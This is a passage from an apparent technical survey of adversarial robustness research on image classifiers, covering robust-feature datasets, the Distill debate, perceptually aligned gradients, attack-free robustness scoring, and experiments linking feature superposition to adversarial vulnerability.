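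## Experiments with altered training data and reconstructed images

Most of the proofs about training assume that the data contain faint patterns that predict the label but stop predicting it under attack. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They altered the training images, trained networks on them with standard training, and measured what the networks had learned.

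### A dataset built from robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5. They treated the activations in its second-to-last layer as the list of robust features, because the network computes its class scores from these alone. Each new training image then took four steps:

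1. Take a training image, say of a ship, and record the robust network's activations for it.
2. Pick another training image at random, say of a dog.
3. Adjust the pixels of the dog image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, so that its activations come close to the recorded ones.
4. Add the result to the new dataset with the label "ship".

The random starting image is there to make all other features useless. Whatever remains of the dog has no correlation with the label, because the choice of starting image ignored the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset in the same way from the activations of a standard network. They tested every network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

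| Training data | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built with the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built with the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

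Standard training on the robust dataset therefore produced a moderately robust network without showing it any adversarial perturbations. AutoAttack did not exist yet, but a similar network, trained on a dataset built starting from random noise, kept 48.27% accuracy under the smaller budget against PGD with 2,500 steps. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, the same team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that no standard ingredient of training, such as the architecture or the optimizer, can explain vulnerability regardless of the data, because this network was trained with all of them.

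The new network still has less than a third of the original robust network's accuracy at the larger budget. Part of the loss comes from the mismatch between altered and ordinary images. In the noise version, robust accuracy at the smaller budget was 77.33% on the altered training images, 62.49% on test images altered in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Because the filter came from adversarial training, we cannot learn from this result how adversarial training found the robust features. The new network may also compute those features differently.

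### Learning from mislabelled images

The companion experiment makes only the fragile patterns useful. For example, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog, using 100 steps of PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5, to make a standard network classify it as a frog. They labelled the altered photograph "frog", although to a person it still shows a dog. In one version of the dataset, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse".

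New networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on ordinary test images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, they reached 63.3% accuracy after training with random labels and 43.7% after training with shifted labels, while guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals, they reached 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted version is the better evidence, even though its scores are lower. In it, a dog's ears and snout always come with the label "frog", so a network that relied on them would classify clean images of dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on the shifted CIFAR-10 images gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network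 instead, the trained network gave the correct class 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5% of the time.

This would also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

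These patterns may not be entirely meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. Their accuracy was well above chance on most of the images.

### Bugs, leaks and distillation

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the mislabelled-data experiment. The dispute was therefore about what the result means.

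Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint robust cues as well as fragile ones. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack raises the feature by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which restores a little of the correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-label dataset, so some leakage occurred, and a more flexible classifier might have found more. After training on the shifted-label dataset, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the shifted-label version.

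Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations need not contain useful features at all. The method looks for a perturbation that fools one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still answer correctly. Such perturbations fooled the chosen ResNet-18 98.6% of the time under an l-infinity budget of 8/255, but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment:

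| Perturbations in the training data (l-infinity) | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned only the false labels, as a person would.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile direction. Its images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where white is +1 and black is −1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust when training stopped after one epoch. When it was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 noisy examples, a change of 0.01 made it fail on nearly every test image. The same effect underlies Bubeck and Sellke's law, in which fitting noisy labels forces a network's output to change steeply with its input.

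Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant only that many adversarial perturbations exploit useful features, so fixing the bugs would still leave networks vulnerable. That seems right, and it is compatible with Nakkiran's summary that standard PGD finds features but bugs are abundant too. Nakkiran's complaint about the definition is harder to dismiss. For any robust feature, one can write down a non-robust function that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset contains non-robust features under the definition. The important question is which of them a network learns, and that depends on the network as well as the data.

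A different worry is that the new network was only copying the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs. He then relabelled the training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 it had misclassified. A new network trained on these images, with no perturbations, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace regards both this and the original experiment as cases of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that distilling features is exactly what they had proposed, and that a new network learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's images, even though their labels also matched a network's predictions. The reply is persuasive, but Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of fragile features. The shifted dataset is evidence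 for such features because, without the perturbations, a network trained on its images would have learned only the wrong labels.

These results do not establish how a network's weights encode the fragile patterns. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the dense mixture that contaminates each neuron points in a direction that correlates with the label. A new network could probably learn from perturbations in that direction, so the experiment fits feature purification about as well as it fits separate robust and fragile features. It may also fit the explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that features overlap because they share neurons.

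### Images with matching representations

The procedure behind the robust dataset is informative in its own right. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used it to ask what an image must look like to produce a given representation. They start from a source image x₁ and search for a change δ that brings its representation R, the activations of the second-to-last layer, as close as possible to that of a target image x₂:

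$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard ResNet-50, the final image still looks like the source, although its representation in the network almost exactly matches the target's. With a robust ResNet-50, the final image looks like the target, whichever source the search began from. This holds even for targets from classes that were not in the training data.

A robust network's representation should not change much under small perturbations, so Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the result went beyond this by limiting how far the search could move from the source. The standard network's representation came close to the target's within a short distance, but the robust network's did not until the limit was far larger than the budget used in training. Adversarial training had therefore changed the representation well beyond the region it covered.

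Researchers also searched for images that maximize the activation of a single neuron. For the robust network, these images contained recognizable patterns that stayed the same whichever image the search started from. The test images that most strongly activated the same neuron contained those patterns too. For the standard network, the search mostly produced images that looked meaningless. Other researchers get clearer images from standard networks by steering the search toward natural-looking images, but this can hide patterns that the network uses.

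Standard and robust networks differ more in some layers than in others. In their Distill replies, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation could move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between two images. By this measure, the first few layers of two older standard networks, VGG16 and AlexNet, were almost as robust as those of a robust ResNet-50.

These pictures show what information a late layer retains, but not how the network computes it, since two networks with quite different circuits could produce the same reconstruction. Researchers also judge the similarity between reconstruction and target mostly by eye.

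### Shape and texture

The reconstructions do not establish that robust networks recognize shapes and standard ones textures, since a patch of fur is as recognizable as an ear. Some evidence does link fragile patterns to fine detail. In another Distill comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer pointed out that networks can learn to classify from only the high-frequency part of images, which looks meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues also mention a version of ImageNet without texture information, which Geirhos and colleagues built to measure how much standard networks rely on shape and on texture. Training on it improved resistance to certain image corruptions, such as those a bad camera might produce.

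Resistance to corruptions differs from adversarial robustness, as does removing texture from the data from adversarial training. A direct test would give a standard and a robust network images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and count how often each network classifies the image by its outline. But a higher count for the robust network could mean either that it recognizes shape better or that it has merely stopped using texture.

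### Why a robust network's gradients resemble the object

The input gradient, which attackers use to find perturbations, can also be displayed as an image. For a standard network it looks like noise, but Tsipras and colleagues noticed that for a robust network it highlights the parts of the picture that matter to a person. Following the gradient towards another class for many steps makes the image resemble the new class if the network is robust, but only makes it grainy if the network is standard. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports the same effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages the network's answers over noisy copies of the input, so adversarial training is not the only cause.

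Ilyas and colleagues derived the effect in a simple model. Two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the best linear classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ. Dividing by the covariance gives a large weight to any direction with little variance, however slightly the classes differ along it. Adversarial training with an l2 budget makes the classifier behave as if the covariance were

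$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. Suppose that μ is (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is (1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate although the classes differ mainly in the first. With λ = 2, the variances become about 1.87 and 0.58 and the gradient becomes (0.54, 0.17). Its cosine with μ rises from 0.20 to 0.98. On this account a robust gradient looks like the object because it points from one class towards the other.

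Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start instead from the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Small changes along the surface turn one natural image into another, while changes perpendicular to it leave the surface and look like noise. A network is off-manifold robust if its output responds much less to perpendicular changes than to changes in general. For very small random noise, Srinivas and colleagues proved that this ratio equals

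$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 4 perpendicular to it, the share is 16/25, or 64%. Cutting the perpendicular part to 1 lowers it to 10%.

The theorem is close to a restatement, since a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes. It doesn't explain why robust training shrinks the perpendicular part of the gradient more than the rest. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, so reducing it raises the ordinary loss, while reducing sensitivity off the surface does not. They have not rigorously proved this for deep networks, but they did test it.

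Researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, gradually increasing the weight on robustness. They used an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images) to estimate the directions along the data manifold. Off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. As the weight increased further, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and clean accuracy dropped steeply. The researchers also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model (an image generator whose gradients point towards more probable images). The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined.

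The peak is some evidence for the off-manifold account over the Gaussian one, in which a larger budget keeps bringing the gradient closer to the line between the classes. This evidence is not decisive because the two accounts measure alignment against different things, and both could be partly right.

A third approach looks at the distance to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. For a linear classifier with weights W and offset α, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives this distance as

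$$\frac{|W^\top x + \alpha|}{\|W\|_2}$$

With no offset, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is the image's length multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. An image of length 10 is 9 units from the boundary at a cosine of 0.9 but only 0.1 units away at a cosine of 0.01. A gradient that resembles the input therefore makes the classifier robust, at least while the network behaves like a linear function.

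*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested whether training for aligned gradients produces robustness without any attacks. It added a penalty to the ordinary loss for gradients that point in the wrong direction. In the simplest versions, the right direction for a class ran from the current image to an image of that class, or to the average of all its images. In another version, the direction came from a diffusion model. Training used no perturbed images, and Ganz and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. Adding the penalty to two forms of adversarial training raised robust accuracy by up to 2.24% and 5.25%, respectively. Alignment is therefore more than a by-product of robustness. However, the result does not favour one explanation over another, because the difference between two photographs points roughly from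 class to class and also contains little noise.

Gradient pictures can also mislead in other ways. Srinivas and colleagues note that some popular methods of explaining a network's answers produce striking pictures that hardly depend on the network. Even a plain gradient may reveal little about a standard classifier. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) notes that one can change such a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A gradient also describes the network only very close to one image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore examines the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and relates the dimension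 of that set to robust accuracy.

### Scoring robustness by gradient structure

If robust networks have distinctive gradients, it might be possible to measure robustness without an attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed such a score in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. They compute one gradient of the loss per image, using the network's own answer as the label, and keep mainly the signs of its entries. They then extract edges from the image and the gradient and measure how well the two sets overlap. The score is the average over ten images, which can be unrelated to the network's task.

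They tested the score on 38 systems in four groups, using photographs of either faces or places as the ten images. They judged it by how often it ranked two systems in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did. Random scores would agree with the attack half the time.

| Group | Entries | Agreement, faces | Agreement, places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, l2 attack | 13 | 96.9% | 95.8% |
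| Image classifiers, l-infinity attack | 14 | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Vision-language classifiers, l-infinity attack | 7 | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| Models that answer questions about images, l-infinity attack | 5 | 76.2% | 69.9% |

The average was 83.7%, about nine percentage points above the best existing method. Scoring all 14 classifiers in the l-infinity group took 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to score one of them on 1,000 images.

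Wang and colleagues shuffled the gradient's entries to random positions to check that their layout mattered. Average agreement fell to 62.1%, so most of the signal came from where the gradient was strong, though some remained after the shuffling.

The results for image classifiers are impressive, but those for the smallest group are much weaker evidence. That group's five models form only ten pairs, and a random ranking gets at least seven of them right about a quarter of the time. The score also depends on smoothing and edge-detection settings, which have 4,608 possible combinations. The figures above use the combination that spread the scores most widely, chosen without looking at attack results. Picking the best combination after seeing the attack results raised agreement to 97.8%, which probably reflects the number of combinations as much as the quality of the score.

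Wang and colleagues compare systems only within a group and offer no general theory linking the score to robustness. They recommend using the score to screen systems before a full attack. The score tended to agree less with attack results among vision transformers, whose gradients often break up into patches. One vision transformer was the most robust of the seven vision-language classifiers under the PGD attack, but it usually ranked fifth by the score.

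## Controlled experiments on features that share neurons

One explanation of how a network's weights encode fragile patterns is that the network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap and attackers can exploit the overlap. Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so most of the evidence comes from toy networks.

### Superposition and interference

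A layer with m neurons produces activations in an m-dimensional space, which has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. A network can still represent more than m features if it gives them nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It causes interference, which means that reading one feature from the activations also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's direction.

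A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. If two feature directions are perpendicular and each lies at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore defines superposition as requiring that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

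In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the inputs are the features themselves. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes n features into m neurons and tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, and the experimenter can weight some features more heavily than others.

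The smallest example has two features and one neuron. The network can give one feature a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. When the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the neuron's activation is 0.8, and so is the output for the first feature. The output for the second would be −0.8, but the ReLU changes it to 0, which is correct. This fails when both features are active, because they cancel. But if each is independently active 10% of the time, both are active on only 1% of inputs. Without the ReLU, the network could not discard the −0.8, and superposition would not be worthwhile.

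Sparsity therefore determines how much superposition a network learns. With five features and two neurons, Elhage and colleagues' network represented only the two most important features when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions (antipodal pairs). At 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about 0.31, and because this interference is positive, the ReLU cannot remove it. Networks offset small positive interference by learning a negative bias b, which subtracts a little from every output.

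Because the experimenter knows the features, the amount of superposition is easy to calculate. A represented feature has a column of length about 1 and an ignored feature has a column of length about 0, so the sum of all squared weights roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the features per neuron:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

### How small overlaps add up

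Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for one feature is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Without superposition, the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but with it they look more like (1, c, −c, c, …), where c is a small overlap. The extra weights rarely have much effect on clean inputs because few features are active at once. But an attacker can change every input slightly, choosing the direction of each change so that they all push the sum the same way.

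Suppose 100 directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible in 20 dimensions, so that a typical pair overlaps by about 0.2. An attacker who may change the input by an l2 length of 0.5 can then move the sum for a chosen feature by 1.12, compared with 0.5 in a network without superposition. The feature's own input contributes only 0.22 of that, and the other 0.9 comes from the remaining 99 inputs, each changed by only about 0.045.

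This is the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that here the many small weights come from fitting many features into too few neurons. More data would not remove them, because superposition lowers the clean loss whenever the features are sparse. The dense mixture in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory makes a network vulnerable in a similar way, but it builds up during training even when there are plenty of neurons.

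Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with l2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. For very sparse inputs, the ReLU outputs are zero 99% of the time, so attacks by gradient descent stalled, a case of gradient masking. They instead used the weights to calculate the most effective perturbation for each feature, then chose the most damaging of these. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per neuron. In a brief test, adversarial training reduced superposition, but only eliminated it when the perturbations reached 80% of the input's length. They were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

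### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis studied this question in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks that each compress 100 equally important features into 20 neurons, varying the probability that a feature is active from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each network with a little random noise followed by one l2 gradient step, again limiting the perturbation to 10% of the input's l2 norm.

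Sparser data produced more features per neuron, and networks with more features per neuron were more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the one exception, a sharp dip in vulnerability around the point where the features formed antipodal pairs.

This experiment directly varied sparsity, not superposition, and the test inputs changed along with the training data. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in test inputs should have worked against their result, because fewer ReLUs are active on sparser inputs, which gives an attack fewer routes to the output. The argument is reasonable, but a comparison on fixed data would be more convincing.

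The adversarial training experiment used new networks trained at the same sparsity levels, with half the loss on clean inputs and half on perturbed ones. At a given sparsity, the robust networks had fewer features per neuron. In the one pair of networks examined in detail, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. The overall pattern of which features overlapped remained very similar.

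Adversarial training therefore reduces superposition in this toy model. It could also make the networks robust in some separate way, so the reduction may not be the cause of their robustness. Gorton and Lewis observed that the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than standard networks with the same number of features per neuron, which suggests that the number of features is not the only factor. They conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are harder to attack than others.

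### Predicting the perturbation from the overlaps

A rebuilding task has no classes, so an attack on it cannot cause a wrong classification. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier instead. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. The network passes the input through a layer with fewer neurons than there are classes, then computes a score for each class:

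$$h = W_e x, \qquad z_c = w_c^\top h$$

The network measures evidence for class c along the vector w_c. In this task, researchers can recompute the correct class after any perturbation, so an attack counts as successful only if the network's answer changes while the correct answer does not. With photographs, they have to assume that a small perturbation does not change the true class.

To push an input from class s towards class t, the attacker wants the largest possible increase in the difference between the two scores. A perturbation δ changes that difference by (w_t − w_s)ᵀW_eδ. For a given l2 length, this is largest when δ points in the direction

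$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, the first layer encoded the evidence for each class c along a direction that nearly matched w_c, the direction the output used to score that class. An attack that tries to change the prediction from class s to class t should therefore change the evidence for each class c in proportion to w_cᵀ(w_t − w_s), which depends only on how the class directions overlap.

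Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes and two neurons. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has the direction (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged, because its overlaps with the other two classes cancel. If class 3 instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the attack changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41. The evidence for class 3 then changes most, even though class 3 is neither the starting point nor the target. Counting features per neuron would not distinguish the two networks, since both have three classes and two neurons.

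The cosine between the perturbation given by the formula and the one PGD found was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 neurons, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output did not change the match in the two larger networks. A close match is expected, because without the ReLU the network is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and the formula states that gradient. PGD would also follow the gradient in a linear network whose features did not overlap. The match shows that the attack follows the overlaps where they exist, but showing that overlaps cause the vulnerability requires removing them.

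With as many neurons as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. They then held the number of neurons fixed and added classes. Robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.2 fell steeply:

| Network | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
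| 5 neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Having more classes may also make the task itself harder, because the two largest totals tend to be closer together, so a smaller error can swap them. In another test, which avoids this problem, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's evidence.

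### Why attacks transfer between toy networks

The formula also implies that a perturbation made for one network should fool another if the second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's. Rotation doesn't change the overlaps, so the best perturbation is the same for both. The formula doesn't explain what would make two separately trained networks arrive at the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together. When all inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours were often active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

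This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks transfer because networks learn similar things from similar data, and it adds a mechanism by which the data could have that effect. The range from 5% to 98% comes from data designed to fix the arrangement or leave it free, so it is weak evidence of where photographs fall. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts learned similar overlaps between their class directions, with cat close to dog, for example. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on millions of other photographs, the fine-tuned classifiers made almost no errors and spaced the classes evenly, in a different order each time. Checking whether attacks still transfer between those classifiers would be a useful test of the theory.

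### Removing overlap from an image classifier

The same group also put narrow layers into real image classifiers. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 2, 3, 5 or 10 neurons just before the output, so that the ten class directions had more or less room. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each of the classes other than the original and the target. They then compared this with the push that the overlaps predict:

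| Neurons before the output | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with predicted push | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues emphasize that attacks on the narrow networks disturb unrelated classes in a pattern that correlates with the one the overlaps predict. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the representation from an effective 29 dimensions to 6 and raised this correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Some of the high correlations are nearly inevitable, however. An attack changes each class's score through that class's direction, and with two neurons there are few ways to move towards the target class without moving the other scores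 in roughly the predicted pattern.

The last column seems more important. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 neurons cut the average overlap to a fifth, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, robust accuracy fell from about 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability does not come merely from a lack of capacity. It is also evidence that overlap between the class directions is not the main reason these classifiers are fragile, because removing most of that overlap should then have helped more. However, all four networks are so fragile that a modest benefit might not show up, and the experiment leaves open how much the features overlap in earlier layers.

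They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Overlap between features creates weaknesses that the toy classifier otherwise lacks, but an attack on a real network exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may not come from superposition.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces the number of features the toy model stores, but they did not show which features it drops. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the network drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to store. Elimadi tested this on the same network of 100 features and 20 neurons, marking 30 features in advance as robust and 70 as non-robust. The values of the robust features were multiplied by 6.0 and those of the non-robust features by 0.2. A feature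 counted as dropped if its column in W had a length below 0.01.

At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features and kept the 30 robust ones. The standard network dropped none at the two highest levels. Low amplitude alone is therefore not enough to make a network discard a feature, and the attack must have been the deciding factor.

However, the chosen amplitudes make this outcome hard to avoid. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average length of an input, and the robust features account for nearly all of that length. The published data code implies a budget of about 1.4 at the lowest of the four sparsity levels and 0.95 at the highest. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, and the non-robust features active in a typical input have a combined length of only 0.5 to 0.7, so the attacker can erase all of them at once with some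 of the budget left. An active robust feature has a value of at least 4.7, far more than the attacker can erase. Because the loss is a squared error, the thirtyfold difference in amplitude also makes each robust feature matter about 900 times as much.

The experiment confirms that adversarial training drops features that the attacker can overwhelm and that the network can lose with little harm to its performance. Li and Li's model predicts much the same for a classifier. Spreading the amplitudes evenly between 0.2 and 6.0 would be more informative, because it would show whether the boundary between kept and dropped features moves with the attack budget. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes.

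The explanation also does not cover the original finding, because all 100 features in Gorton and Lewis's networks have the same distribution, so none is less robust than another before training. Elimadi repeated that experiment too, and adversarial training still made the network drop more features. Something other than a built-in difference between features must have determined which ones were dropped, perhaps the random starting weights. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, because the effect appears consistently there. At 0.98 and above, both standard and adversarially trained networks keep all the features.

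The paper's further claim that the dropped features interfere more than the kept ones deserves little weight as printed. The paper calculates interference from WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix with one row and one column per neuron, but the overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. Even if the formula is only a misprint, the calculation rescales the columns of W before comparing them, and a dropped feature's column is so short that its direction may be little more than numerical noise. These problems do not affect the count of dropped features.

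### Sparse autoencoders and the ResNet-18 test

In a real network, W is unknown because the features are unknown. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of one layer. It rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b), \qquad a' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

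Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction, and each entry of z is the amount of that direction in a. The dictionary has several times more entries than the layer has neurons. Training minimizes

$$\|a - a'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. If the layer stores sparse features in superposition, the dictionary directions should resemble those features.

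A good score on common tests does not prove that an SAE has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose dictionary directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests.

Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a stand-in for superposition. They took ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained SAEs on the output of each of the four main stages. The reasoning was that a layer with more superposition has more features in total and more active on each image, so an SAE limited to 8, 16 or 32 entries should reconstruct it less well. They found that the more robust the network, the lower the error. (The paper gives the stages 256 to 2,048 channels, which fits a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 ends with 512.)

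Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would lower the error, but there are other possible explanations. Adversarial training might confine the activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. It might also remove small, irregular variations that no dictionary captures well. They rescaled each network's activations to a common mean and spread, which rules out the simplest artefact. But the error measures how well a few dictionary entries can describe a layer, which depends on more than overlap.

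They also counted how many dictionary entries were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by slightly activating many interfering features. FGSM raised it only to 128, but one-step attacks like FGSM usually fool standard networks too, so evidently not every successful attack needs extra active features.

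An SAE trained on clean images could also misrepresent attacked ones. Stevinson and colleagues checked for this in a different network, a vision transformer, by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the network finish its computation. On attacked images, accuracy stayed between 1% and 2% in three of the four layers tested and rose to 11% in the last, so the reconstruction preserved most of what made the attack work.

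### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs differently and reached a different answer. They add up how strongly each dictionary entry is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share p_i of the layer's activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

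$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

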